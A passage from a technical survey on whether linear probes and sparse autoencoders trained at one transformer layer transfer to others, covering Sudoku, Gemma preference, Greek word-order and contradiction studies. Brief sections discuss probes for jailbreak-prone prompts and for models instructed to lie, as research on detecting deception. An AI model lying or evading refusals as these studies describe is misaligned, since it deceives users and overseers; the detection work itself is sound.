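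A third option is to divide each activation by its own length, both when fitting the probe and when applying it. This removes the growth of the residual stream with depth and needs no statistics from the target layer. But it also discards any information in the length. If a few coordinates are very large, they determine most of the length, so a change in them rescales all the others.

Such outlier dimensions can distort the raw test too. If a probe has a weight of only 0.02 on a coordinate that rises by 200 between two layers, every projection rises by 4, as in the shift example. Belrose and colleagues found that layer 4 of Pythia-12B introduces two outlier dimensions large enough to dominate the covariance of the activations. Lenses transferred worse from layers with these dimensions to layers without them than in the opposite direction.

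To test whether outlier coordinates explain a transfer failure, one can set them to zero at every layer, refit all the probes and recompute the matrix. These coordinates might carry information about the property, so the refitted probes' scores on their own layers need checking too. If those scores fall, the new matrix describes a different, weaker set of probes.

### Comparing directions without running the probes

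The cosine between two probes' weight vectors is a shortcut that needs no test data, but both vectors must first be in the same units. For probes trained on standardised activations, this means comparing their raw directions, w/σ.

Even then, outlier dimensions can dominate the result. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* compared the difference between class means in a base model with the same difference in its distilled successor. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the raw cosine similarity ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were held out. Dividing both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations made the similarity much more stable.

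A low cosine between two probes is hard to interpret, because the probes may rely on different coordinates that carry the same information. Gilg and colleagues trained probes for task preferences at layer 32 of Gemma-3-27B while the model played seven personas. The average cosine between the probes of different personas was only 0.09, but every probe predicted every other persona's preferences to some degree, with an average correlation of about 0.44 from layer 25 to layer 53.

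Two reference values make the cosine between two probes easier to judge. The first is the spread expected by chance. In a 768-dimensional residual stream, cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of about 0.04, so a cosine of 0.2 is low but very unlikely to be accidental. The second is the cosine between two probes trained at the same layer on separate halves of the training data, which falls below 1 because of sampling alone. If that cosine is 0.6, a cosine of 0.55 between probes at neighbouring layers is not evidence of drift.

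A frozen probe can also fail even when the layers share a direction for the property, because it has also learned something specific to its source layer. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) raise this concern in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, which studies probes that read numbers from a model's activations. Besides filling the usual matrix, they trained probes on all layers but one and tested them on the layer left out, which favours features that work at many layers. This test is easier than transfer from a single distant layer, since for most layers the training data include neighbours on both sides. Leaving out several adjacent layers at once would make it harder.

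### Error bars

Scores vary with the examples in the test set. The bootstrap measures this variation by randomly drawing examples from the test set, with replacement, to form a new one and computing the score again. After 1,000 repetitions, the interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the scores. Examples derived from the same original should be drawn together. For N, the frozen and refitted probes should use the same draws, because a difficult draw lowers both scores and the effect partly cancels out in the ratio.

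Scores also vary with the training data. To measure this variation, each random seed should select a new training sample, because ordinary logistic regression gives practically the same weights each time it is fitted to the same data. Cross-validation also changes the training sample, but its training sets overlap. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that its intervals are too narrow because any two of its eight folds shared six of their seven training groups.

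In a matrix with 1,024 cells, about 50 will pass a 5% significance test by chance. Neuroscientists deal with this by testing connected patches of cells. *Sensory modality- and load-dependent changes across cortical working memory representations* gives a typical procedure. It subtracts the chance level from the scores, then flips their signs at random 1,000 times, each time recording the total t-value of the largest patch. A patch in the real data counts as significant if its total exceeds 95% of the random totals. Zacharopoulos and colleagues used a similar test on their layer matrix, with a stricter 1% level.

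A significant patch shows that transfer occurs somewhere in that region, but some of its cells may not be above chance. The test also needs independent repetitions. Brain studies can use their participants for this, but a study of one model has only its folds or training samples, and if these overlap, the test will produce too many false positives.

### Reading the result

Most failures leave a recognisable combination of accuracy, AUC and refitted score:

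| Symptom at the target layer | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| AUC matches the refitted probe, but nearly all examples fall in one class | Shifted scores, or scores that have shrunk below the threshold | Compare the mean and spread of scores at the two layers, then re-centre |
| AUC and accuracy hold up, but probabilities are too extreme or too cautious | Changed scale | Rescale all activations by one factor |
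| AUC is above 0.5 but below the refitted probe's | Rotated direction, or a source probe fitted to noisy data | Compare with both diagonal cells, then try a probe trained on several layers |
| AUC is near 0.5 and the refitted probe does well | Information in a perpendicular direction, or outlier dimensions swamping the score | Remove the outlier dimensions and refit at every layer |
| AUC is well below 0.5 | Reversed direction | Check the label coding, then confirm the reversal on new examples |
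| Frozen and refitted probes are both near chance | No linearly readable information at the target | Leave the cell out of any claim about direction |
| Transfer works from i to j but not from j to i | Different noise levels or outlier dimensions | Compare the diagonal scores and repeat without the outliers |

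## Experiments in which probes work across a band of layers

Two experiments from 2026, one on a small transformer that solves Sudoku and the other on a 27-billion-parameter chat model, produced transfer matrices with a solid square of high scores. The Sudoku results are easier to interpret because the puzzle determines the correct output of every probe.

### Sudoku probes from layers 4 to 7

Kniazev and Fijalkow trained an eight-layer model with a 576-dimensional residual stream. The training data consisted of 2.7 million puzzles, each written as a list of moves. Each list begins with the given digits, followed by a marker that ends the clues and then the moves of a solver that sometimes guesses and backtracks. On 150,000 unseen puzzles, the model filled in 98.4% of cells correctly and solved 97.5% of the grids.

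Probes for the digit in each cell never exceeded about 80% accuracy. The rules of Sudoku constrain units (rows, columns and boxes), so Kniazev and Fijalkow also tried probes for whether a given digit was already present in a given unit. With 27 units and nine digits, this takes 243 yes-or-no probes per layer. Each is a logistic regression on the activation at the marker that ends the clues. The researchers trained the probes on 5,120 puzzles and tested them on 1,280, all held out from the model's own training.

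The score, exact match, counts a digit as correct only if the probes are right about it in all 27 units. This is a strict measure, since probes that were each right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would score only 44% (0.97²⁷). Refitted probes still reached 100% in the middle layers and did not get worse at layer 8.

When applied without retraining, probes from layers 1 to 3 failed at every later layer, while probes from layers 4 to 7 worked almost perfectly at one another's layers. Kniazev and Fijalkow conclude that this representation of the board is absent in the early layers, appears at layer 4 and remains stable through layer 7.

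The results are good evidence of stability between layers 4 and 7, because exact match requires both the probe's direction and its offset to fit, so neither can have moved far. Low scores are weaker evidence that the representation is absent, since a probe from layer 3 could rank every example correctly at layer 5 and still score close to zero because its offset no longer fitted.

Another set of probes suggests that part of the representation exists by layer 3. These 729 probes predict whether a digit could legally go in a given cell. A digit is legal if it is missing from the cell's row, column and box, so each probe's direction should be roughly the sum of three directions, one for each of these units. If those three are perpendicular and equally long, the probes for two cells should have a cosine of 1/3 if the cells share one unit and 2/3 if they share two. At layer 6 the averages were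 about 0.33 and 0.65. At layer 3 they were already well above zero but uneven, ranging from 0.31 to 0.56 for one shared unit and from 0.65 to 0.89 for two. Probes for cells that share no unit had a cosine near zero at both layers. The model therefore seems to organise the board by units before layer 4, though less uniformly than at layer 6.

### Patching the Sudoku directions

To find out whether the model uses these directions, Kniazev and Fijalkow changed them and watched the next move. They took 300 boards on which the model was about to place a digit in a cell, along with the state one move later, when the digit was in place. Then they copied part of the later activation into the earlier one:

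x′ = x₁ + Σ (ŵ·x₂ − ŵ·x₁) ŵ

Here x₁ and x₂ are the activations before and after the move, and ŵ is a probe direction scaled to length one. The sum runs over the three probes for the digit in the cell's row, column and box. If later layers rely on these directions, the patched model should behave as though the digit were already placed, and the move should become unlikely.

Before patching, the move had an average logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) of 16.8. Patching at the most sensitive layer, in the middle of the network, lowered it by about 25 and changed the model's top choice in more than 99% of cases. In 73% of cases the new choice was a legal move, so the patch usually changed the model's choice without breaking its computation.

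The patch also had an effect at layers whose probes didn't transfer. At the earliest layer it lowered the logit by 14, and even at the least sensitive layer it changed the top choice in 95% of cases. The early layers may already hold usable information about the units. The effect may also arise because the two activations probably come from different kinds of token, the first from the marker and the second from a move, and early activations still depend heavily on the token itself. A comparison with random directions would help to separate these explanations, but the patching results don't include one. The experiment supports the claim that the model uses the directions, but it appears to use each layer's own probes, so it doesn't test whether layer 4's directions would have the same effect at layer 7.

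### The same Sudoku probes later in the puzzle

When each probe stayed at its own layer but read later positions in the list of moves, exact match fell towards zero because the offsets no longer matched the share of statements that were true, which rises as the board fills. Each digit on the board makes three of the 243 statements true, one each for its row, column and box, so a puzzle with 25 clues begins with 75 true statements (31%) and ends with all 243 true.

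AUC hardly changed, and even for the layer 8 probes it fell only to about 0.98 partway through. Near the end, the layer 8 probes' mean squared error approached 1.0, the worst possible value for predicted probabilities. They assigned probabilities near zero to true statements but still ranked them above false ones nearly perfectly.

Kniazev and Fijalkow report AUCs for transfer across moves but not across layers. AUCs for the layer matrix would show how many of the failures of the probes from layers 1 to 3 come from offsets alone.

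### Preference probes in Gemma-3-27B

In the Gemma experiment, by contrast, Gilg and colleagues scored transfer with a correlation, which ignores offsets, but the property they probed has no independent definition. They used the model's choices between pairs of tasks to fit a utility for each task, a number that is higher for tasks the model tends to choose. The 6,000 tasks included ordinary chat requests, mathematics problems, harmful requests and prompts that put values in conflict.

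The probes are ridge regressions on the activation at the token that closes the user's turn. The researchers fitted them on 4,000 tasks, used 1,000 more to set the penalty and tested them on the remaining 1,000. They trained probes at 20 layers, from layer 2 to layer 59 of the model's 62. Each cell of the matrix is the correlation between a frozen probe's predictions at the target layer and the held-out utilities.

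When probes were tested on the layer they were trained on, the correlation rose smoothly from about 0.6 at layer 2 to 0.825 at layer 32, then declined slowly. Within the block of layers that begins at about layer 26, scores for probes tested on other layers stayed close to the same-layer scores. Probes transferred poorly between the early and late layers in both directions.

Any two probes from layers 29 to 59 had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and neighbouring probes in this range had one of at least 0.8. The probes from layers 2 to 17 were less similar to each other, and were nearly perpendicular to those from layers 29 to 59.

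Gilg and colleagues read the two matrices as evidence of a single axis that is stable across most of the network. This is a narrow majority, since layers 26 to 59 make up 55% of the model. The share is exactly half if counted from layer 29, where the block of similar cosines begins.

Within the late block, the single-axis reading fits fairly well. A cosine of 0.8 between probes at neighbouring layers is about what refitting at one layer can produce. When Gilg and colleagues refitted the layer 32 probe without one of their five task sources at a time, its cosine with the original ranged from 0.705 to 0.959. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) found similar variation in two smaller models. Each probe was trained five times, with a different set of questions held out each time, and the least similar pair had a median cosine of 0.82 in one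 model and 0.84 in the other. The difference between class means was much steadier, at 0.99, so it may be a better vector to compare across layers.

A cosine of 0.5 is lower than any of these refits, which suggests some turning between the ends of the block. It seems to cost little accuracy. For two probes applied to the same activations, the correlation between their scores is

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

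where Σ is the covariance of the activations. If two coordinates have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, probes that each read one of them have a cosine of 0 but scores that correlate at 0.9.

For the same reason, the low cosine similarities between early and late probes do not by themselves rule out a single axis, but these probes also fail the transfer test. The single axis therefore applies to the later half of the network, and the early probes predict preferences in some other way.

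### What the early preference probes may be reading

The layer 2 probe explains about half as much of the variation in utilities as the layer 32 probe (squared correlations of 0.36 and 0.68). It might do this from the wording and topic of a task alone. For instance, harmful requests tend to have low utilities, and a probe could identify many of them without using any information about the model's preferences.

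An experiment at layer 32 shows that such shortcuts exist. Gilg and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. Accuracy barely fell on tasks like those in training, but on tasks from a topic the probe had not seen, it collapsed after the first removal. Many directions at this layer predict utilities, but only the original one generalises well across topics. Probes at early layers may rely on directions that generalise poorly, like the others found here. Holding out a topic at every layer, not just the late ones, would test this.

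*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) got a different result with the Othello model. It trained probes for the state of each square after layer 5, with 99.4% accuracy, then removed the probes' directions and trained new probes. The new probes scored 33%, which is chance for three classes. A linear probe could find no other copy of the board, so a frozen probe's failure at a nearby layer would be much stronger evidence here that the board's directions had changed.

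A patching experiment in Gemma suggests that the late block begins where the model writes something new into the token that closes the user's turn. Gilg and colleagues showed the model two tasks, then replaced the activation at that token with one from a prompt listing the same tasks in the opposite order. If the token already held the choice, the model should switch tasks. Patching any single layer up to layer 24 almost never caused a switch. The switch rate rose over layers 25 to 27, stayed above one half from layer 28 to layer 34, and fell to nearly zero at layer 35. The rise coincides with the start of the block, at about layer 26, but this is not conclusive because the probes were trained on prompts with one task and this experiment used two.

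Stability across layers also doesn't mean that the model depends on the direction. Deleting the preference direction from every token left 98 to 99% of Gemma's choices unchanged, while deleting a random direction changed more of them. The Sudoku patch nearly always changed the move, but it wrote a misleading value into a direction instead of deleting one. Adding the preference direction to a task's tokens does change Gemma's choices. Gemma can probably make the same choices in other ways when the direction is deleted.

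### Other matrices

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a prompt would get past a model's refusals. Accuracy declined gradually with distance from the layer a probe was trained on. Probes transferred better to deeper layers than to earlier ones, and non-linear probes worked across a wider range of layers than linear ones.

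*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports a layer-by-layer matrix for five safety concepts, but between two models. It takes probes from Qwen-7B, which has 28 layers, and applies them to the larger Qwen-2.5-14B after fitting an alignment for each pair of layers. The alignment uses no labels from the target model. The average AUCs were:

| Source layer in Qwen-7B | Target layer 12 | Target layer 24 | Target layer 36 | Target layer 48 |
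|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.815 | 0.872 | 0.850 | 0.633 |
| 14 | 0.838 | 0.929 | 0.914 | 0.858 |
| 21 | 0.821 | 0.916 | 0.911 | 0.855 |

This experiment fits an alignment to each pair of layers, so it doesn't test frozen transfer. The alignment can absorb at least some changes of direction, so the remaining losses are more likely to reflect what the probes read. Layer 48 clearly contains the information, because probes from layer 14 reach 0.858 there. The 0.633 score is probably due to the layer 7 probe, or to an alignment that had too little information to use. When the target was a Mistral model, probes from layer 7 scored only 0.59 to 0.63 at all four layers tested, while those from layers 14 and 21 scored 0.84 to 0.88.

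An AUC such as 0.63 also needs to be compared with the AUCs of arbitrary directions, which can be far from 0.5. If the classes differ along a few directions with very large variance, almost any vector will separate them to some extent, giving an AUC above or below 0.5. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) made this comparison for a probe moved to a new dataset. Many of the probe's AUCs fell within the range for arbitrary directions, including two that looked strikingly low, 0.22 at layer 8 and 0.18 at layer 11. For a layer matrix, one would score a few hundred random directions at each target layer and count a cell as transfer only if its AUC lies outside their range.

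### What the edge of a block marks

The blocks start at similar relative depths. The Sudoku block begins at layer 4 of 8, the Gemma block at about layer 26 of 62, and the strong rows in the Qwen-7B matrix somewhere between layers 7 and 14 of 28. In Sudoku and Gemma, refitted probes also reach their best scores at about these depths. After that, a direction can last simply because later layers write little along it. In the Sudoku model the direction remains useful through the last layer, since Kniazev and Fijalkow found 91 neurons in that layer's MLP that respond when a cell has only one legal digit left. In Gemma the direction is still readable at layer 59, well past the layers where patching the token affects the choice.

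Comparing the scores of probes refitted at layers on either side of a band's edge gives a first clue to the edge's cause. In the Sudoku experiment, these scores rise to near-perfect at layer 4, so the edge mainly marks where the information becomes linearly readable. In the Gemma experiment, they rise smoothly even where transfer breaks, so the edge marks a change of direction, and probably also a change in what the probe reads.

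Probes trained at different layers can detect different properties and still have the same accuracy. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple true and false statements, and the probes were near-perfect from layer 4 onward. On negated versions of such statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0, while those from the middle layers did well. The early probes would behave this way if they detected whether a subject and a description belong together, because adding "not" reverses a statement's truth but doesn't change that association. Accuracy on simple statements would not reveal this difference between layers, but testing each layer's probe on a second dataset where the two properties disagree would.

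*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) gives a way to separate the effects of changing the dataset and changing the layer when both change. It scores a probe on the new data at its original layer, with the same weights at the target layer, and after retraining on the original data at the target layer. The difference between the first two scores measures the effect of changing the layer, and the third shows how much retraining recovers. If a probe trained on the new data still does better than the retrained probe, the two datasets probably require different features.

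Directions can also rotate in later layers, after the model has separated the classes. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct either to answer honestly or to lie, and compared the direction from false to true statements under each instruction. By the middle layers, true and false statements formed separate clusters under both instructions, and the two directions were roughly parallel. In later layers the directions became perpendicular, then nearly opposite, so at least one must have turned by about 90 degrees or more from the direction they had shared. A probe fixed along that shared direction would fail to separate true from false statements under at least one instruction, or would reverse them, much as the late-layer syntax probe of Zacharopoulos and colleagues fell below chance on early layers.

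With many probes per layer, one can also test whether a single rotation maps one layer's directions onto another's. *MetaOthello* (2026) did this for two games instead of two layers. Its probes for standard Othello and for a variant with altered rules had an average cosine of about 0.67, and a rotation fitted at each layer raised this above 0.90 at most layers. The same test on the 243 Sudoku probes from layers 3 and 4 could show whether layer 4 rotates layer 3's directions but keeps their arrangement. In a wide residual stream, however, a rotation can bring almost any set of nearly perpendicular directions close to another set of the same size. The test would therefore need a control in which the probes are paired randomly across the two layers, and the correct pairing should fit clearly better.

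## When a transferred probe fails or reverses its answers

A frozen probe with an AUC of 0.2 at the target layer still separates the classes, since flipping its answers would give 0.8. The model may have reversed a representation between the two layers, but a misplaced threshold, a weak source probe or a badly split dataset can produce similar results.

### How a score falls below chance

A misplaced threshold alone can lower accuracy far below 50%, as it did for the Sudoku probes. If the probe assigns every example to one class, its accuracy equals that class's share of the test set, which might be only 15%.

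A constant shift in the activations cannot by itself lower a probe's AUC. The gap between a frozen probe's mean scores for the two classes is w·δ, where w is the probe's weight vector and δ is the positive class mean minus the negative class mean. If the layers in between add an opposite difference along w that is larger than the original, w·δ becomes negative and the AUC falls below 0.5.

A transferred probe can reverse its answers even if the difference between the class means, δ, does not reverse direction. Suppose δ is (3, 1) at the source layer and the noise variance is 3 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. The best linear probe divides each coordinate of δ by its noise variance, which gives w = (1, 1) and an AUC of 0.92. At the target layer, the noise is the same but δ is (3, −4). The two differences are only 72 degrees apart and share the same first coordinate, but w·δ falls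 from 4 to −1 and the frozen probe's AUC falls to 0.36.

Arbitrary directions can also score far below 0.5, as the random directions in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* did. Getting the same AUC on new test data does not rule out an arbitrary direction, because any fixed direction has a fairly stable AUC on one kind of data. In that study, the AUC at a given layer had a standard deviation of at most 0.025 across five regenerations of the test data. Retraining the source probe on new examples is a better check, since a direction that came from noise would probably change.

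The same study also found below-chance accuracy when a probe was trained and tested at the same layer. The data came in pairs, two versions of one question with opposite labels, and a random split often put one version in the training set and the other in the test set. Each of those test examples was nearly identical to a training example with the opposite label. Held-out accuracy at layer 8 was 24%, and rose to 56% when both versions were kept on the same side of the split.

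### Word order in Greek

Zacharopoulos and colleagues explicitly claim a reversal between layers. They studied Llama-Krikri-8B, a Greek and English model built on Llama 3.1. Greek marks grammatical roles with case endings, so speakers can change the word order without changing the meaning. Each test sentence contained a relative clause, as in "the teacher that the student likes is leaving". The clause's subject came before its verb in the canonical version and after it in the non-canonical version. The researchers generated 128 sentences from templates so that both versions used the same words, then repeated the analysis with 1,024 sentences.

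Their probes were logistic regressions that predicted the word order from four summary statistics, not directly from the residual stream. For each sentence and layer, the researchers computed the mean, variance, skewness (how lopsided the values are) and kurtosis (how heavy their tails are) of the activations of all tokens after the word for "that".

Zacharopoulos and colleagues trained probes to distinguish canonical from non-canonical word order. Probes refitted at each layer did better than chance from the early layers on, peaked in the middle of the network and declined towards chance at the end. From about layer 5 to layer 19, a probe trained at one layer worked at a wide range of others. But when the researchers trained a single probe on layers 20 to 31 together and tested it on each earlier layer, its AUC was significantly below 0.5 across a run of early layers, where it labelled 99.3%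 of the non-canonical sentences as canonical. The signs of the probe coefficients also flipped at around layer 22. The researchers conclude that late layers recode word order towards the canonical form rather than losing it.

The 99.3% figure is weak evidence for this because the probe also labelled 98.0% of the canonical sentences as canonical. It gave nearly every sentence the same label, and its accuracy was 49.3%, which a shift in the scores would also produce. Zacharopoulos and colleagues argue that information loss would not produce such a one-sided bias. However, a misplaced threshold would produce one whether or not information is lost. The threshold is likely to be misplaced here because the residual stream tends to grow with depth and variance is one of the four features. The median and spread used to normalise the features probably came from the late layers, because using each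 test layer's own median would probably have put sentences on both sides of the threshold.

The bias towards "canonical" is also separate from the reversal. A reversed direction would make the probe mislabel canonical and non-canonical sentences equally often, so the bias comes from the shift.

The two percentages are consistent with a small reversal. Under the normal model used earlier for d′, they imply a separation of −0.40 and an AUC of about 0.39. This estimate is rough because the 1.3-point difference between the percentages amounts to less than one sentence per layer in the smaller set.

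The case for reversal therefore rests on the AUC and the coefficient signs. The pattern recurred in the larger set and in two variants of the model, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of the 128-sentence set. But the source probe is poorly suited to this test, because it pools layers from both sides of the sign change at layer 22, and the last of those layers hardly encode word order in these features. A clean reversal should also make probes from the middle layers score below 0.5 at late layers, but Zacharopoulos and colleagues describe AUCs there as approaching 0.5. Training a separate probe at each late layer would give a clearer answer.

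Coefficient signs are hard to interpret because a probe also uses its weights to cancel noise. Suppose one feature is the signal plus noise, s + n, and another is the noise alone, n. The weights (1, −1) recover s exactly, although the second feature contains no information about the class. If a later layer turned the second feature into −n, the best weights would become (1, 1), so the second coefficient would change sign even though the first feature still encoded the signal in the same way.

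Neuroscientists deal with this by converting the weights into an activation pattern:

a = Σw

where Σ is the covariance of the training data, as in *Distractor anticipation during working memory is associated with theta and beta oscillations*. If s has a variance of 1 and n a variance of 4, the pattern in this example is (1, 0) both before and after the change, which correctly shows that only the first feature carries the signal. In the Greek study all four coefficients changed sign together, which noise is less likely to cause. The four statistics come from the same activations, though, so they may not be four independent pieces of evidence.

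Even a real reversal in all four statistics would not show that a direction in the residual stream had reversed, because multiplying every activation by −1 reverses every direction but flips only the mean and skewness, leaving the variance and kurtosis unchanged. The Greek results suggest that the relation between word order and the overall distribution of activations changes late in the network. Testing whether a direction reverses would require probes on the full activation at a fixed token.

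### Contradictions the model misses

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, report error rates far above 50% on logical inference. Their main model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, classified statements as either following from a premise or contradicting it. It was almost always right when the statement followed, as in "Alice is a friend of Bob, so Bob is a friend of Alice". But it missed all 4,957 contradictions in the test, such as "Alice is married to Alice" given the premise "Alice is married to Bob".

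Yuan and Vlachos trained probes on the first 20% of the network's layers to predict whether the model's answer would be correct. The probes were wrong in 0.75% of cases for Llama and 3.2% for Gemma-4-E4B. When applied to the last 40% of layers, they were wrong in 86.1% and 86.3% of cases, respectively.

The researchers take an error rate well above 50% as a sign of systematic anticorrelation. They suggest that when the model misses a contradiction, it is about to answer "entailment", so by the late layers the activations for missed contradictions have moved close to those for true entailments. An early-layer probe then misclassifies these failures as successes. The alternatives they mention are covariate shift, which is a general change in the distribution of activations between layers, and compression, in which late activations collapse towards a few points that correspond to the model's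 possible answers.

None of these explanations requires a reversal. If the failures become indistinguishable from the successes, the probe may classify everything as a success. Its AUC would then be about 0.5, and its error rate would equal the share of failures in the data.

That share was probably about 85% for Llama. Yuan and Vlachos's steering results report 15.0% accuracy for Llama before steering and 123,998 corrected predictions, which implies about 146,000 predictions, 85.0% of them wrong. The probe dataset was similar in size, at about 145,000 observations. The same calculation for Qwen-3.5-9B gives about 223,000 predictions, 58.9% of them wrong. Its late-layer probe error was 58.5% on about 222,000 observations. If these are the same data, a probe that always predicted success would have nearly the reported error rates.

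The result for a fourth model, a distilled version of DeepSeek, also suggests that the error rates follow the model's failures. The reported probe error was 97.3% in the early layers themselves, where a change between layers can't be the cause, and the model's failure rate before steering was similar, at 96.5%.

Yuan and Vlachos also trained a small neural network with 128 hidden units as a non-linear control. It was wrong in 83.4% of late-layer cases, and they conclude that a non-linear probe can't recover the information either. But in the main analysis they describe training probes on early layers, while in an appendix they describe training the network on late layers. If the network was trained on early layers, the result shows only that a non-linear probe also fails to transfer. If it was trained on late layers, it did much worse than it would have by always predicting failure, so the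 labels or the scoring may be at fault. Reporting the frozen probe's AUC and refitting a linear probe to the late layers would help to settle what happened.

### Deception probes and the choice of layer

Changing the dataset can also push a probe's score below chance. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* trained probes on three kinds of deception in Google's Gemma 3 models: false answers to factual questions, deception by a character in a role-play, and answers that contradict the model's beliefs. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the probe for false factual answers had an AUC of 1.00 on the kind of deception it was trained on but 0.147 on belief contradictions. Both scores come from the same layer, so basis drift did not cause the reversal.

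The choice of layer could still matter, since each probe ran at the layer that was best for its own dataset, and another layer might suit the new dataset better. The study tested this with the three-way comparison described earlier, taking as the new layer the one that is best for the new dataset. The mean AUCs on the new dataset were:

| Condition | 12B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| C1: original probe, original layer | 0.711 | 0.602 |
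| C2: original probe, new layer | 0.622 | 0.441 |
| C3: retrained probe, new layer | 0.663 | 0.574 |

(The values for C2 follow from the reported differences between conditions.)

Moving the frozen probe to the new layer lowered the mean AUC by 0.089 in the 12B model and 0.161 in the 27B model. Retraining the probe at the new layer recovered about half of the loss in the 12B model and four fifths in the 27B model, so most of the larger model's loss came from moving the weights unchanged. The retrained probes still did slightly worse than the original probes did at their own layers, and their AUC was 0.336 (12B) and 0.425 (27B) below that of probes trained on the new dataset. The study concludes that the kinds of deception have different representations and that a layer mismatch doesn't explain the failed transfer.

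That conclusion is plausible, but the numbers behind it have problems. C1 is supposed to repeat the study's main transfer test, whose scores average 0.575 and 0.418, well below the 0.711 and 0.602 in the table. Averaging also hides reversals. AUCs of 0.147 and 0.774 average about 0.46, which is close to chance, although both probes separate the classes fairly well. The "best" layer often barely beat the others. For false factual answers, probes scored above 0.996 at every layer beyond the first 30% of the network, and the 95% interval for the peak layer in the 27B model ran from layer 9 to layer 61. Retraining at every layer would show whether some other layer transfers better.

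At least one reversal persisted in the 27B model, where the belief probe had an AUC of 0.298 on factual questions even after retraining at the best layer for those questions. A likely reason is that some of these probes respond to something other than deception. Between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" factual answers were correct even though the model had been told to lie, and the probe flagged them as deceptive just as well as it flagged real lies. It probably responds to the instruction, or to the style the instruction produces. A probe that learned a style accompanying deception in one dataset would have an AUC below 0.5 on a dataset where that style accompanies honesty.

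### What to check, and in what order

Re-centring comes first because it takes the least work. In the Greek study, a separation of −0.40 would give an accuracy of about 42% after re-centring, whereas a pure shift would give 50% or more. Reporting the error rate for each class, as Zacharopoulos and colleagues did, also helps, because a single accuracy figure can't show that the probe gave every example the same label.

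The next step is to compute the AUC. A value below 0.5 should be compared with the AUCs of random directions and of a source probe retrained on new examples, with paired examples kept together.

The third step is to refit the probe at the target layer. If the refitted probe works and the frozen one does not, the class difference may have moved or the noise may have changed. *The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans* notes that in brain recordings, a failure to generalise shows a different format only if the noise is stable. To separate the two explanations in a transformer, one can measure w·δ and the spread of scores within each class at both layers. If w·δ has stayed the same and the spread has grown, the frozen probe failed because the noise changed.

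Directions are worth comparing only after that. In a real reversal, the cosine between the class-mean differences at the two layers should be clearly negative, but in the earlier example with an AUC of 0.36, it is +0.32. Class-mean differences or activation patterns are safer to compare than probe weights. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, the cosine between the probe weights and the class-mean difference at the same layer was above 0.95 in the earliest layers but only about 0.75 near layer 15, so comparing probe weights at one layer with a class-mean difference at another could look like drift.

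The last check is to intervene on the model's activations. If the model uses a reversed code in its late layers, adding the early layer's direction there should push its output towards the opposite class. Another option is to delete a direction and compare the effect with that of a control deletion of matched size. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this in small transformers trained on formal languages. Deleting the probe's directions lowered performance by 32% on a parity task and 64% on a bracket-matching task, while energy-matched control deletions had almost no effect.

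An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason, so it needs testing on examples the model already gets right. Yuan and Vlachos added a steering vector that raised Llama's accuracy in their contradiction tests from 15% to 100%. When they applied the same vector to entailments, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the vector mostly made the model answer "contradiction" whatever the input.

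## Applying a sparse autoencoder unchanged at another layer

An SAE moved to another layer needs thousands of directions and thresholds to still fit, whereas a probe needs only one direction and one offset. Ghilardi and colleagues' SAEs for Pythia-160M have eight latents per dimension of the residual stream, or 6,144 in total, and all of them contribute to the same reconstruction. A single latent that fires on the wrong tokens adds an error to the reconstruction at each of those tokens, even if the others still work.

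Shifting or rescaling a probe's scores doesn't change its AUC, but an SAE's reconstruction has to have the right centre and length. If the layers in between add the same vector v to every activation, each latent's encoder value changes by the dot product of its encoder direction with v. Latents that point along v may start firing on every token, and those that point the opposite way may stop firing.

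### Measuring reconstruction

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the squared error with the variance of the activations:

FVU = E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the mean activation. An FVU of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than returning the mean for every token. A moved SAE can have an FVU above 1. For a frozen test, h̄ should be the target layer's mean. Using the source layer's mean would add the distance between the two means to the denominator and make the FVU too low.

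FVU gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, so it can hide large errors elsewhere. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measured this in models where a few huge values put most of the variance along one direction. If that direction has a share p of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the FVU for the remaining directions is about 1/(1 − p) times the reported FVU. In the middle of GPT-2, p was 0.970, a factor of 33, and in Pythia-160M it was 0.934, a factor of 15. The paper's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained.

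Moving an SAE can also produce the opposite distortion, where FVU is high almost entirely because of error along the main direction, even if the SAE reconstructs the rest as well as it did at its source layer. With 97% of the variance along the main direction (p = 0.97), an SAE that misses 30% of that variance and 14% of the rest has an FVU of 0.97 × 0.30 + 0.03 × 0.14, or about 0.295. Reporting FVU with and without the main direction distinguishes the two cases.

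L0, the average number of latents active on a token, can be used to detect thresholds that no longer fit. But it doesn't show which latents are active, and a latent that goes from firing on 1% of tokens to firing on all of them raises L0 by only 0.99. A TopK SAE has the same L0 at every layer by design, so L0 can't be used to detect a poor fit there.

### Measuring the effect on the model

The cross-entropy loss score measures how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. Cross-entropy (CE) loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so lower is better. The score is

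(CE with deletion − CE with the SAE) / (CE with deletion − original CE)

where "deletion" means setting the activation to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than deletion scores 0 or less.

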